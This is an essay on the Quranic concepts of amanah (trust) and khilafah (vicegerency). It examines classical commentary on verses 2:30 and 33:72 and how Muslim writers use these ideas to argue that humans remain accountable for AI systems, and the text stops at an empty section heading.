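# Amanah and khilafah: trust and vicegerency in Islam as grounds for human accountability over AI

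## Amanah, khilafah and the claim about AI

Amanah and khilafah are two ideas from the Quran, the scripture that Muslims hold to be God's speech to the Prophet Muhammad in seventh-century Arabia. Amanah means a trust, something a person holds for another, keeps on the owner's terms and must answer for. Khilafah is the role of a khalifah, the word God uses in the Quran for Adam, or humankind, when He announces whom He will place on earth. Translators render khalifah as "successor" or "deputy", and the choice matters a great deal. In recent years Muslim scholars, academics and journalists have applied both ideas to artificial intelligence. Their central claim is that people hold their powers, including the power to build AI systems, on God's terms and so must answer for what those systems do.

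### The two verses

The khalifah appears in chapter 2, verse 30 of the Qur'an (2:30), where God tells the angels, "I am putting a successor on earth." The angels object that such a creature will cause damage and shed blood, while they already praise God. God replies that He knows things they do not.

The word translated as "successor" is khalifah, and the some two dozen English versions of the verse on the website quran.is show how far translators differ over it. Abdul Haleem has "successor", Pickthall "viceroy", Taqi Usmani "deputy", George Sale "substitute", and Al-Hilali and Khan "generations after generations". Abdullah Yusuf Ali chose "vicegerent", an old English word for someone who exercises power on a ruler's behalf and so has a superior to report to. "Successor" implies only that one person comes after another, and scholars still argue over which sense the verse supports.

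Khalifah is also a political title. Abu Bakr, who led the Muslims after Muhammad's death in 632, was the first khalifah in this sense, and the English word "caliph" comes from this title. Writers on AI almost always use the word to mean Adam's role, which they call "vicegerency" when they understand it as acting on God's behalf.

The trust appears in chapter 33, verse 72 of the Quran. In Yusuf Ali's translation, available on al-quran.info, God offers "the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth and the Mountains". They refuse it, "being afraid thereof: but man undertook it". The verse then describes the human being as unjust and foolish, an odd description of a trustee. Commentators have had to explain this, and also what the trust is, because the verse does not define it. One common answer, given in *What is meant by amaanah* on the Sunni question-and-answer site IslamQA, is obedience to God's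 commands, with reward for obeying and punishment for disobeying.

Yusuf Ali's note is more useful for the general idea. He writes that the giver expects the trustee to use the thing in his keeping in a certain way, but the trustee has the power to use it otherwise: "There is no trust if the trustee has ..." If a neighbour locks her jewels in a safe and gives a friend the key, the friend is the trustee because the friend could betray her. On this account, a trust needs an owner, a thing, and a holder who could misuse it.

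Neither verse refers to the other, and they are thirty-one chapters apart. Later readers connect them, usually by saying that whoever accepted the trust thereby became God's representative on earth. Most Muslim writers on AI take this connection for granted.

### Who can be answerable

The argument about AI draws heavily on a developed theory among medieval Muslim jurists of who can owe obedience to God. Taklif is the state of being bound by God's commands and answerable for obeying them. A person in that state is called a mukallaf, defined in law as a sane adult whom the command has reached. Alaghbri (2020), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif*, quotes the jurist al-Baqillani (died 1013), who defined taklif as imposing on the servant "what the servant finds a burden and hardship in".

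Alaghbri studied five jurists of the Ash'ari school, one of the main schools of Sunni theology, and found that they thought of taklif as a kind of speech from God to a human hearer. Speech must be understood to count as speech, so the conditions for being a mukallaf are mostly conditions on the mind: maturity, reason and comprehension. Al-Amidi (died 1233) required the hearer to grasp that the words are a command or a prohibition, that reward and punishment follow, that God is the one commanding and that one must obey Him. He allowed that a small child or an insane person may catch the gist, but held that this is not enough, and he compared addressing someone without reason to addressing "an inanimate object or a beast". Puberty matters only as a practical marker, a visible sign that the law uses because reason grows gradually and cannot be seen.

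Al-Ghazali (died 1111), perhaps the best known of the five, argued that complying with a command requires intending to comply, and that nobody can intend what they do not comprehend. Objects and animals do not comprehend commands, so he concluded that they have no obligations. Hammad (1987) sets out this argument in *Ghazali's Juristic Treatment of the Shari'ah Rules in al-Mustasfa*.

The jurists treated liability for damage separately from sin. Al-Zarkashi (died 1392) held that if a child or an animal destroys something, the child's guardian or the animal's owner must compensate for the loss, even though the child has not sinned.

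The intention in al-Ghazali's chain is closely related to niyyah, a concept in worship and everyday ethics. Niyyah is the intention with which a person does an act and by which God judges it. WikiShia, an encyclopedia of Shia Islam, cites the eleventh-century scholar al-Tusi, for whom niyyah mediates between knowledge and practice. *A Prophetic Hadith on "Intention"*, a commentary on a Kuwaiti website, gives the example of a person who may bathe either to become ritually pure or simply to get clean. The movements are the same, and only the intention makes the first an act of worship.

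### How the sources carry authority

According to Hammad, al-Ghazali held that only God can originate a rule. A prophet or jurist who pronounces one is passing on what God has laid down, and any Muslim may ask him for the proof. This is why Muslim writing on AI argues so much from texts. An author who wants to bind the reader's conscience has to show where the obligation comes from.

The Quran ranks first. Muslims broadly agree on its wording but disagree about its meaning. Commentary that explains the meaning is called tafsir. A great commentator's reading carries weight because of his learning, but readers can, and often do, prefer another's.

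The Prophet's example ranks after the Quran in authority, and Muslims know it through hadith, reports of what he said or did. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) describes how invented reports spread in early Muslim cities such as Kufa, in Iraq, and how scholars responded by putting the burden of proof on the person passing the report on. They graded reports by reliability after examining each chain of transmission and compiling biographies of the narrators. The saying that deeds depend on intentions is among the strongest. Ali, in *The Power of Niat Sebagai Landasan Etos Kerja Perspektif Hadis*, calls it sound in both its chain and its content, and Islam.wiki's *Niyyah (Intention)* locates it in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, which Sunnis rank highest. An argument about AI would be much weaker if it relied on a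 poorly attested saying, even an apt one.

Neither the Quran nor the Prophet's example mentions computers, so jurists have to extend what they find there. One method is analogy. The Federal Judicial Center's *Islamic Law*, a guide from the research agency of the United States federal courts, explains it as asking whether the reason behind an old rule also covers a new set of facts. The guide ranks scholarly consensus just below the Quran and the Prophet's example, but consensus is hard to establish in practice. Even classical scholars disputed what counts as consensus, and they distinguished express agreement from silence (Public Discourse, 2016). AI is too new for a consensus of that kind.

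A Muslim with a question about AI can get a fatwa, a qualified scholar's answer. Hewer (2016), in *GCSE Islam, Sources, Law in practice, Background 1*, stresses that a fatwa is a learned opinion, not a court ruling, and that another scholar may answer the same question differently. No office has authority over the scholars to settle such differences. IslamWeb's *Quran and Sunnah are the only authority for Muslims* (2007), itself a fatwa, tells a reader that Muslims have no equivalent of the pope. However, RE:Online's *Authoritative leadership*, a page for teachers of religious education, names al-Azhar in Cairo and, for Shia Muslims, the leading ayatollahs as widely respected authorities.

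Modern philosophers have less formal standing than any of these. The Moroccan thinker Taha Abderrahmane derives an ethical system from the trust that humans accepted, and his readers judge it on its merits.

A sentence such as "Islam teaches that humans are God's vicegerents" may report the words of a verse, a commentator's reading of them, or a modern author's extension of that reading. These are not equally well supported, so an argument that relies on such a sentence needs to establish first which of them it reports.

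### Who makes the claim about AI

No central body issues a Muslim position on AI, so the claim comes from many different writers. AbuTaleb and colleagues wrote for the Yaqeen Institute, which publishes research on Islam for a general readership. They say they offer general principles and leave definitive rulings on particular cases to further work by scholars and specialists. They describe technical work as a form of stewardship, their translation of khilafah, and want engineers and executives to see it that way.

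University authors are the largest group. In *Al-Istikhlāf framework in the age of artificial intelligence*, Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz (2025) start from the Quran's descriptions of the human being as both God's slave and khalifah. Because the deputy remains a servant, the authority of vicegerency is limited. They conclude that Muslims should help shape how AI is developed and governed, not simply consume it. *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur'anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah*, an article in a University of Malaya journal, pairs the trust with ihsan, excellence in conduct. Rehman and Khalid (2026) argue in *Conscience after Code* that current AI governance regulates visible conduct but gives too little guidance on how the people who design or deploy a system come to judge well. Abdul Hamid raises a more concrete worry about Islamic finance in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial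 Intelligence and Its Adoption*, asking who has legal capacity when software completes a sale and no human being has willed that particular transaction.

Lay writers and the press also make versions of the claim. The Arab News opinion piece *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate* says the Arab-Islamic world has an ethical framework that can guide AI toward accountability. DigiBangla Tech's *AI and Ethics* reports a talk by Professor Kasule, who listed vicegerency and bearing the trust among five attributes that raise humans above other beings and warned that AI in medicine could lead to a loss of human control.

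### The argument in four steps

These authors differ in emphasis and few of them set the reasoning out in order. Put in order, it runs:

1. Humans hold the earth and their own powers in trust from God.
2. A trustee answers to the owner.
3. A tool cannot answer for anything.
4. So the people who make and use an AI system must answer for what it does.

The premise that humans hold the earth in trust depends on verses 2:30 and 33:72, so disputes about their meaning affect it directly. If khalifah in 2:30 means only "successor", that verse doesn't make humans answerable to a superior, and the premise rests on 33:72 alone. If the trust in 33:72 is a set of religious duties, a further argument is needed to show that it covers computer chips and electricity. Writers who accept the premise still disagree about the terms God set for the trust. Some think God wants the earth built up and developed,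 while others stress keeping it in balance, and the difference matters a great deal for how much power and water a data centre may use.

A trustee answers to the owner almost by definition. AbuTaleb and colleagues support this claim with a well-known hadith, "Every one of you is a shepherd and is responsible for his flock", and apply it to the developers and executives whose products reach billions of people. A critic can accept all of this and raise a harder objection, that the divine owner may add nothing because courts, regulators and secular ethics already hold companies to account.

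The claim that a tool cannot be answerable comes from the theory of taklif. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that AI systems have no sentience, will or moral agency. In Islamic law, an AI model therefore cannot count even as the direct or indirect causer of a harm, because only a mukallaf can be either. This argument depends on what AI systems are, so it leaves open what would follow if an artificial being understood commands and formed intentions.

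The conclusion that makers and users are accountable also assumes that somebody is accountable for every harm. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, make this assumption harder to defend. Abdul Hamid's trading software, which can rebalance a portfolio with no person involved, is a simpler system of a similar kind. Such a system could cause a loss that its maker could not have foreseen and its user had no chance to prevent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to have had the knowledge or control that blame requires.

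The usual remedy is human oversight, which means that a person can understand, correct or stop what an AI system does. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention human approval of a system's actions, along with guardrails and layers of verification. They argue that because people can build in such constraints, harm generally traces back to someone's decision to release a system that was not ready, and liability stays with the programmer, the deployer or the user. There is still dispute over which tasks a person may hand to a machine and how to divide the blame when several people contributed to the harm.

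## Whether the Quran calls humans God's deputies

The phrase "God's deputy" (khalifat Allah) does not occur in the Quran. In *Überprüfung der Lehre des Gottes Kalifen in Anbetracht des Umweltschutzes*, a German-language study of the doctrine and the environment, Shavarani finds the idea in commentary, theology and mysticism but not in the scripture itself. In verse 2:30, God says He is putting a khalifah on earth but does not say whose. Readers have variously taken the khalifah to be that of the jinn (invisible beings whom God made from fire), the angels, earlier generations of humans, or God.

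### Where the word occurs

The Arabic root kh-l-f has to do with coming after. *Human Vicegerency in Verse 30 of the al-Baqarah Chapter* (Mosavikani and Aryan, 2024) traces the root through the classical dictionaries, where its meanings include standing behind, taking another's place, and changing. The word khalifah can mean either a successor, whose predecessor has gone, or a deputy, whose superior is still in charge.

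David Johnston's chapter *Adam as God's Khalīfa* notes that God uses the singular, khalifa, only twice in the Quran, once for Adam and once for David, the prophet and king. The plurals, khala'if and khulafa', are more common.

| Verse | Word | Who holds the role | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | khalifah | Adam, or humankind | The angels expect corruption and bloodshed |
| 38:26 | khalifah | David | He must judge with truth and not follow desire |
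| 6:165 | khala'if | "You" | A test through what God has given |
| 10:14 | khala'if | "You", after earlier peoples | God will see how they act |
| 35:39 | khala'if | "You" | Whoever disbelieves bears the cost |
| 7:69 and 7:74 | khulafa' | The peoples of Ad and Thamud | They must remember God's favours |
| 27:62 | khulafa' | "You" | God counts it among His favours |

Several of the plural verses are clearly about succession and make sense without the idea of a deputy. Ad came after Noah's people, whom God had drowned, and Thamud came after Ad, whom He had also destroyed.

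David is a harder case because he was a king. An unsigned islam.wiki essay on the word, *معنى الخليفة في القرآن الكريم*, treats 38:26 as a commission to one king on stated conditions and warns against extending it to everyone. That seems right, but the verse also shows that khalifah can name an office and that its holder has a judge above him, since God goes on to threaten those who forget the Day of Reckoning. The verse doesn't settle whether David ruled on God's behalf or simply succeeded Saul.

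Commentators on 2:30 have therefore disagreed about whether the khalifah is Adam or the whole human race, and about whom the khalifah follows or represents. Most answers to one question are compatible with most answers to the other. For example, one scholar can hold that all humans represent God, and another that only Adam and a few of his descendants do.

### From the jinn to the caliph

The early commentators mostly took *khalifah* to mean one who replaces another. Wadad al-Qadi studied them in *The term "Khalifa" in the early exegetical literature* (2015, reprinting a 1988 article). According to Liew's *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah*, she concluded that Mujahid ibn Jabr (died 721), Muqatil ibn Sulayman (died 767) and Sufyan al-Thawri (died 777) identified the khalifah with Adam and humankind, who had taken the place of the jinn or the angels on earth. All three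 lived at least partly under the Umayyads, who ruled the Muslim empire as caliphs until 750. A commentator who wanted to please the court could have said that God meant the reigning caliph, but al-Qadi found that these men generally did not go to great lengths to do so.

The story behind the replacement reading appears in reports that Ibn Kathir (died 1373) collected in his commentary, which ParallelQuran's *Mushaf View* prints in Arabic alongside a shorter English version. In one report, whose chain of transmission goes back to the Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas, the jinn lived on earth first and killed one another. God sent Iblis, the Quran's Satan, against them, and Iblis and his followers drove the jinn to the islands and the edges of the mountains. God then settled Adam on the land. Another report puts the jinn on earth two thousand years before Adam.

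This story explains rather well how the angels could predict bloodshed, since they had already seen it happen, but its authority is much weaker. In *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture*, whose argument Mehdi Berriah sets out in a detailed review, Lazhar (2023) finds nothing in 2:30 or the prophetic tradition to support it. He suspects that it came in with the isra'iliyyat, lore that Muslims took over from Jewish and Christian storytellers. Two modern commentators, Rashid Rida and Ibn Ashur, had already attributed it to Persian and Greek mythology.

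Both sides can quote the commentator al-Tabari (died 923). Liew credits him with bringing the vocabulary of the historical caliphate into the discussion of the word. Al-Tabari wrote that people call the supreme ruler a khalifah because "he replaces the one who was before him". In this explanation, the word still means a successor, here to a caliph who has died.

But Ibn Kathir also quotes a passage in which al-Tabari comes close to "deputy of God". It starts from a report that al-Suddi, an early commentator, attributed to Ibn Abbas, Ibn Mas'ud and other Companions of the Prophet. The angels ask God what this khalifah will be, and God replies that the khalifah will have offspring who spread corruption, envy one another and kill one another. Al-Tabari inferred that, on this report, the killers and the khalifah must be different people. So he paraphrased the verse as God's announcement of "a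 khalifah from Me", who will stand in for God in judging justly among His creatures. This khalifah is Adam, along with whoever takes Adam's place in obeying God and judging justly. As Ibn Kathir quotes him, al-Tabari then describes the khilafah in the verse as one generation taking the place of another, citing 10:14 in support.

The words "from Me" are al-Tabari's gloss and do not appear in the Companions' report as Ibn Kathir gives it. The gloss also limits the role of deputy to Adam and those who obey God and judge fairly, which excludes the people who do the damage. It therefore does not support modern writers on AI, who want to tell a careless developer that he is God's deputy and has betrayed the position, because on al-Tabari's paraphrase a person who does serious wrong was never acting as a deputy.

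Commentators on 2:30 began using the title khalifat Allah itself later. Liew (2016), *The Caliphate of Adam*, finds that from the twelfth century onwards al-Baghawi (died 1122), Ibn al-Jawzi (died 1200), al-Razi (died 1209) and al-Qurtubi (died 1272) emphasised Adam's role as God's deputy, who carries out God's rulings, commands and punishments. These duties closely resemble those that theologians and jurists such as al-Mawardi and al-Ghazali had listed for the caliph. Liew's explanation is that Sunni scholars had by then worked out a systematic theory of the caliphate, which gave commentators new terms for describing Adam.

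Liew does not treat this as propaganda, since a commentator who bent the Quran to serve a dynasty would have ruined his scholarly reputation. Commentators read law and theology, wrote in some of the same genres, and described Adam in the terms available to them. Al-Qurtubi went furthest, calling 2:30 "the basis for the appointment of an imam and a caliph" and adding a full legal discussion of how to appoint one.

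Al-Baghawi and al-Razi support the phrase "deputy of God", but the deputy they had in mind was something like a magistrate. A modern author who cites them needs a further argument to get from Adam enforcing divine rulings to all of humanity holding its technology on God's behalf.

Not every commentator accepted the title. Liew names the Andalusian Ibn Atiyyah (died 1147) as its most explicit opponent. Two centuries later, Ibn Kathir leaned towards reading khalifah as a reference to the succession of generations. He thought that God could not have meant Adam alone, because Adam was a prophet and the angels' complaint about bloodshed was plainly about his kind. He supported this with other verses that use the same root, including 6:165 and 27:62. Al-Qurtubi had claimed that all the interpreters took the khalifah to be Adam, but Ibn Kathir replied that this was doubtful and that the disagreement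 was extensive. He still reproduced a shorter form of al-Qurtubi's discussion of the caliphate, which suggests that commentators did not feel obliged to choose a single reading.

### Can God have a deputy?

The most important argument against "deputy of God" is theological. The Damascene jurist Ibn Taymiyyah (died 1328) argued that a khalifah stands in for someone who is absent, for example through death or travel, and God is never absent. He sees and sustains everything at every moment and needs no one. Ibn Taymiyyah cited a report that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, was once addressed as God's khalifah and answered that he was the khalifah of God's messenger, which was enough for him. Ibn Taymiyyah also reversed the relation, arguing that God stands in for absent humans. In a well-known prayer for travellers, the Prophet calls God the khalifah who looks after the family at home.

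The objection still has defenders. In a recent fatwa, Mubashir Ahmad Rabbani says that 2:30 refers to Adam's descendants succeeding one another, not to successors of God, adding "May Allah forbid". The Shia scholar Sadeqi Tehrani argued that representing God would imply that God is either absent from running the universe or unable to run it. He added that a deputy must resemble the one he represents, and the Quran teaches that nothing is like God.

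Mosavikani and Aryan, who side against Sadeqi Tehrani, answer both points. They cite the lexicographer al-Raghib al-Isfahani (died 1108), who lists absence, death and incapacity as reasons why one person may act for another, but also includes honouring the person who acts. A king who sends his daughter to open a bridge, for example, may be able to go himself. As for resemblance, they hold that a deputy has to match the principal only in the matters handed over, just as an ambassador needs authority to negotiate but not royal blood.

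I find the reply about honour fairly convincing as far as it goes.

It removes the theological objection to God having a deputy but does not show that God announces one in 2:30. Showing that requires evidence from the passage itself, and the Shia philosopher and commentator Tabatabai (died 1981) offers some.

Tabatabai starts with the angels' protest, in which they object to the khalifah's bloodshed and mention their own praise of God, as if putting themselves forward for the post. He argues that this praise would be a good qualification for representing God but would have little bearing on replacing some extinct creature. The knowledge that God then gives Adam, he adds, would also be irrelevant to a mere replacement. Because God never denies that the khalifah will shed blood, Tabatabai concludes that the khalifah is the human species and not Adam alone. Modern writers can draw on this reading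 for a universal deputyship, which al-Tabari's paraphrase does not support.

The angels' protest supports the deputy reading less strongly than it seems to. Ibn Kathir takes them to be asking why God would create such a creature when, if He wants worship, they already worship Him. On that reading, their mention of praise makes sense without assuming that God is appointing a deputy. Mosavikani and Aryan think Tabatabai is right overall, but they concede that three verses he cites to show that all humans hold the role (7:69, 10:14 and 27:62) appear to describe only humans succeeding one another.

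Lazhar objects to the other reading, "successor". Every species reproduces and replaces itself, he argues, so God would have had no reason to summon the angels to announce that humans will too. He concludes that khilafah must be a task rather than the succession common to all living things. A defender of "successor" can answer that God was announcing a new kind of creature. Ibn Kathir quotes the early historian Ibn Ishaq as saying roughly this, describing the khalifah as an inhabitant who will settle the earth and is not one of the angels. On balance, the passage permits "deputy" but does not require it.

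### How old the idea is

Some contemporary critics go further and call human vicegerency a modern invention. According to Lazhar, they argue that neither the Prophet nor the first three generations of Muslims knew the idea, and that it began with the Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh (died 1905) and his disciple Rashid Rida. Lazhar rejects this view and has collected a good number of sayings about vicegerency attributed to the Prophet, his Companions and the generation after them.

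How much these sayings prove depends on their chains of transmission and exact wording. Al-Suddi's report shows how much can depend on a later scholar's gloss, and Ibn Kathir dismissed some of the other reports he collected on 2:30 as unreliable borrowings. Still, al-Tabari's paraphrase alone rules out a nineteenth-century origin. *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God* (Aryan and Mostashreq, 2025) cites another early report, from the Shia scholar al-Tusi, who attributed to Ibn Mas'ud the view that the khalifah's task is to judge among creatures.

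The critics have a stronger case about the theory of vicegerency. Lazhar finds that medieval scholars often mentioned vicegerency as the purpose of human life but never studied it as a subject in its own right, so it stayed vague. They mostly used the word khilafah for the political institution. The few who paid more attention to the broader idea, such as al-Raghib and the mystic Ibn Arabi (died 1240), worked in what Lazhar considers a framework foreign to revelation. The historian Ibn Khaldun (died 1406) treated vicegerency as a fact about human existence rather than a task. Aryan and Mostashreq, who accept that humans are God's deputies, similarly complain that many past commentators never seriously asked what a deputy's responsibilities were.

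Madrasa Discourses' *1.4.9 Islamic Vicegerency*, a notice for one of Lazhar's lectures, links authors' new interest in vicegerency to modernity, when Muslim communities wanted a broader account of human activity than a list of permitted and forbidden acts. Lazhar thinks many of these authors were looking for an Islamic alternative to Western materialism and relied on isolated verses. Most reduced the deputy's role to building on the earth and using its resources, a view he rejects. In his own theory, the deputy keeps the balance that God has set in the soul, society and nature. This is a serious proposal, but it dates from 2023, and an author who cites it should not present it as what Muslims have always believed.

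The best-known modern versions of this idea are political, and they provoked the Sudanese philosopher Jaafar Sheikh Idris (1931–2025) to write *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?* According to islam.wiki's *Editorial Introduction* to a summary of the work, his targets were Abul A'la Mawdudi and Sayyid Qutb, two of the most influential Islamist thinkers of the twentieth century. They had treated humans as deputies with authority to govern and reshape society in God's name. Idris replied that the Quran often uses khalifah to mean succession and that it reserves sovereignty for God. In the same summary, he describes people as trustees who neither own what they manage nor set the terms on which they hold it. He worried that "deputy" inflates human authority, but he still wanted to hold people accountable.

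### What is left if "successor" is right

If Ibn Kathir was right that Quran 2:30 refers to generations succeeding one another, the verse would not call humans God's deputies, and the claim that they exercise power on God's behalf would lack its main supporting verse. Humans would still be accountable, because elsewhere in the Quran God attaches a test to succession itself.

In 10:14 God tells people that He made them successors to earlier generations to see how they would act. The verse before it says that He destroyed those generations when they did wrong. A successor in this sense faces the same test. In 6:165 God says He made people successors and raised some above others in rank to test them through what He has given them, and He calls Himself both swift in retribution and forgiving. In 35:39 He adds that each person's unbelief counts against that person. Al-Tabari used 10:14 to explain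 what a khalifah is, so the link between succession and scrutiny predates modern interpreters.

Zishan Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, reaches a similar conclusion through historical analysis. He compares the Quranic khalifah with vicarious kingship, in which a king rules on another's behalf, in the Syriac tradition of Middle Eastern Christianity. He argues that the Quran leaves no room for a messianic ruler who fulfils history, or for God to replace one group of believers with another. In his view, the word mainly expresses the political nature of human beings, each of whom is continuously accountable to the Creator. The verses about Ad and Thamud do not obviously contradict him, since the peoples they replaced had rejected their prophets. His argument does not have the authority of a classical commentary for a believer, but it shows that a historian can arrive at individual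 accountability without making anyone God's deputy.

Even if the reading "deputy" is wrong, the AI argument's premise that humans are answerable does not rest on 33:72 alone. A developer's skill, money and computing power fit easily under "what He has given you", and the test in 6:165 clearly applies to the difference in rank between a large company and its users. An author can cite several verses for the claim that God will ask people how they used these things, without settling the dispute over 2:30.

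Some common conclusions are harder to defend if humans are successors rather than God's deputies. An essay in Critical Muslim quotes 6:165 and then presents humanity as "the vicegerent of God on earth and thus the steward of nature". The plural in that verse supports succession and a test, but stewardship needs further argument. So does the claim that humans must keep command over intelligent machines because God appointed humans to rule. Being a successor under test does not imply such an appointment, although there may be other good reasons for people to stay in command.

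A test is also different from a trust. In 6:165 God tests people through what He has *given* them, and people usually own what they are given, whereas a trustee does not own what he holds. Muslims have other grounds for believing that everything belongs to God, but the verse in which He explicitly offers humans a trust is 33:72.

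## What the trust refused by the heavens was

Classical commentators on 33:72 asked what God had offered, why the heavens refused it, and why He called the creature who accepted it unjust and ignorant. None of their readings concerns machines or any other artefacts, so any use of the verse for AI extends them, though some of their answers make this much easier than others.

### The wording

God says that He "offered" the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, and the commentators argued that these did nothing wrong by declining. Al-Tabari includes a report from Ibn Abbas in which they decline out of reverence for God's religion, fearing that they would fail to keep it, and not out of disobedience. Al-Razi made the same point by contrasting them with Iblis, who refused to bow to Adam. God commanded Iblis to bow but only offered the trust to the heavens, and Iblis refused out of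 pride, while the heavens declined because they thought themselves too small.

The human being then "bore" it. The Arabic verb, *hamala*, is the ordinary word for carrying a load. The two adjectives that follow, *zalum* and *jahul*, are intensive forms, closer to "very unjust" and "very ignorant", and translators disagree about how much to soften them. Ahmed Ali's translation has "a faithless ignoramus", while the Kanzul Imaan translation renders the first adjective almost sympathetically, as "the bearer of cruel hardship".

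Verse 33:73 completes the sentence begun in 33:72. God will punish hypocrites and idolaters, men and women, and turn in mercy to believers, men and women. According to al-Tabari, the human being took on the trust so that God would do both.

### Duties, deposits and a murder

On the most common reading, the trust is the set of duties that God lays on people. IslamQA lists Ibn Abbas, al-Hasan al-Basri, Mujahid and "most of the commentators" as supporting it. Al-Tabari records many versions of this reading, several as short scenes. In one, Adam asks what the trust is, learns that he will be rewarded if he fulfils it and punished if he neglects it, and accepts. He then remains in paradise only for about the time between the afternoon prayer and sunset.

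Some early authorities named particular duties as part of the trust. Ubayy ibn Ka'b, a Companion of the Prophet, included a woman's chastity. Abu al-Darda, another Companion, included the washing that Islamic law requires after sex. Other people can't easily check whether someone has fulfilled either duty, just as they often can't check what a trustee does. A writer on AI could draw a parallel with AI companies, since outsiders rarely learn which safety tests a company skipped.

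Al-Tabari's second group of reports concerns what people entrust to one another. In a hadith that Ibn Mas'ud passed on, death in God's cause wipes out every sin except breach of trust. On the Day of Judgment, a man who failed to return something entrusted to him is ordered to return it, and he pleads that the world has gone. He finds the thing at the bottom of hell, just as it was, and carries it up on his shoulder. When he thinks he is getting out, it slips, and he falls after it for ever. According to the hadith, there are also trusts in prayer, fasting and speech, and the gravest trusts are deposits, goods that one person leaves with another for safekeeping.

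The third reading is based on a story about Adam's son Cain. Adam had to travel to Mecca and asked the sky to look after his children. The sky refused, and so did the earth and the mountains. Cain agreed, promising that Adam would come back to find his family as he would wish, and then killed his brother Abel. On this reading, Cain is the unjust and ignorant human in the verse. The story fits the verse poorly because Adam makes the offer in the story, whereas God says "We offered" in the verse.

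Al-Tabari concludes that the verse refers to every kind of trust, both in religion and between people, because God does not single out any one of them. Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir* also reconciles the early views, but more narrowly. He lists versions of the first reading (obedience, religious duties, prescribed punishments, prayer, fasting) and finds no contradiction among them, since all refer to accepting commands and prohibitions along with their reward and punishment. But he then quotes a hadith about trustworthiness in trade. In it, a man sleeps and the trust leaves his heart, with only a mark like the blister from a hot coal remaining, and people go on buying and selling though hardly anyone honours the trust.

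Al-Tabari's broad reading is probably the most useful for AI. Medical records that patients leave with a hospital are rather like a deposit, and the old reports treat a hospital's passing them to an AI developer without permission very severely. An AI model is harder to treat as a deposit. If a company built it with its own money, nobody entrusted it to the company, so the argument has to rest on the company's duties to God and to the people the model affects.

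Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues (2025) take a similarly broad view in *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan Melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam al-Quran*, the University of Malaya article that pairs the trust with excellence in conduct. They collect six places where the Quran mentions amanah and sort them into five themes, including human responsibility, leadership and commercial dealings. They interpret the verses before connecting the themes to technology, which lets readers accept the exegesis and still question the application.

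### The trust as authority

Other readers think God offered authority. *Explanation of the Divine Trust*, a Persian-language study, reports that the Shia philosopher Mulla Sadra (died 1640) and Tabatabai both thought earlier commentators had been guessing and had overlooked the basic point that the holder of a trust must return it safely to its owner. The study identifies the trust either with God's guardianship as vested in the Prophet and in Ali, his cousin and the first Shia imam, or with perfect servitude to God. The first reading gives little support to a general claim about engineers, because it concerns the rightful authority of particular people. Perfect servitude is at least something anyone can aim at.

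Some modern readings are much closer to what writers on AI need. Akram Nadwi's *The Meaning of "Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth"* equates the trust with khilafah, citing 2:30, and describes it as a duty to govern the earth by God's law. A commentary excerpted on quran.is takes the trust to be power that God has given humans for a time, as a trial. AI is plainly a kind of power, so this reading extends easily to it. Nadwi's reading depends on khalifah meaning "deputy", which 2:30 allows but does not require. The commentary's reading is safer, since 6:165 also says that God tests people through what He has given them.

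### Whether the offer took place

Many commentators doubted that God had literally offered the trust to the mountains. Coşkun (2016), in *Zemahşerî Tefsirinde Emanet Âyeti*, traces the figurative reading from al-Zajjaj (died 923), al-Maturidi and al-Nahhas to the twelfth-century commentator al-Zamakhshari, whose defence of it was the fullest and made it influential. Al-Zamakhshari pointed out that Arabs often made objects speak. In one saying, if fat were asked where it was going, it would answer that it was going to straighten what was crooked, because fat hides an animal's defects. On his reading, God similarly conveys how heavy the trust is by imagining that even the mountains would refuse it. Coşkun considers this reading better argued than the alternatives but thinks it leaves some questions without a satisfactory answer.

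Yusuf Ali's notes on al-quran.info also treat the heavens, earth and mountains as symbols. A mountain has no will, and an earthquake is only a movement in the earth's crust, so a mountain cannot hold a trust.

Al-Zamakhshari also set out a stranger reading, which goes back to al-Zajjaj. In Arabic, a person who holds on to a trust instead of handing it over can be said to "bear" it, so to bear a trust is to betray it. On this reading, the heavens refused to betray the trust and kept it by obeying God, while the human being betrayed it. This explains the harsh adjectives very well. It also fits al-Hasan al-Basri's remark, quoted by al-Tabari under 33:73, that the hypocrite and the idolater are the ones who betrayed the trust. But it fits badly with all the reports in which Adam hears the terms and agrees to them, and it has remained a minority view. If it were right, things without minds could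 keep a trust, which would complicate the claim that machines cannot.

### Was the trust chosen or imposed?

The poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal (died 1938) gave the best-known modern statement of the view that humans chose to accept the trust. In *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam*, he described the human being as "the trustee of a free personality which he accepted at his peril". For Iqbal, the trust is freedom, including the freedom to ruin oneself.

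The early reports are less clear. In one that al-Tabari traces to al-Dahhak, Adam tells God, "I take it on", and God replies, "I have laid it on you." Al-Dahhak evidently saw no need to choose between Adam's consent and God's imposition.

If the offer is a figure of speech, there was no moment of consent. Al-Razi defined the trust as taklif, which he understood here as a command to go against one's own nature. Nobody asks a mountain to walk or the sky to come down, so taklif of this kind doesn't arise for them. Shah Wali Allah of Delhi (died 1762), building on al-Ghazali and al-Baydawi, explained the figure phrase by phrase. In his reading, God's "offer" is a comparison of taklif with what each creature is fit for. The heavens' "refusal" is their lack of that fitness, and the human "bearing" is the possession of it, so people are bound because they are fit to be.

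In the version with consent, Adam's agreement to the trust doesn't show that an AI developer agreed to it, and it is unclear why an ancestor's promise should bind anyone born thousands of years later. Shah Wali Allah's account avoids this problem, since a developer who can understand God's commands is answerable whether or not anyone asked her. In any case, she chooses to build a particular AI system, so the argument for holding her to account doesn't need an earlier act of consent.

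### Does each person hold it, or the species?

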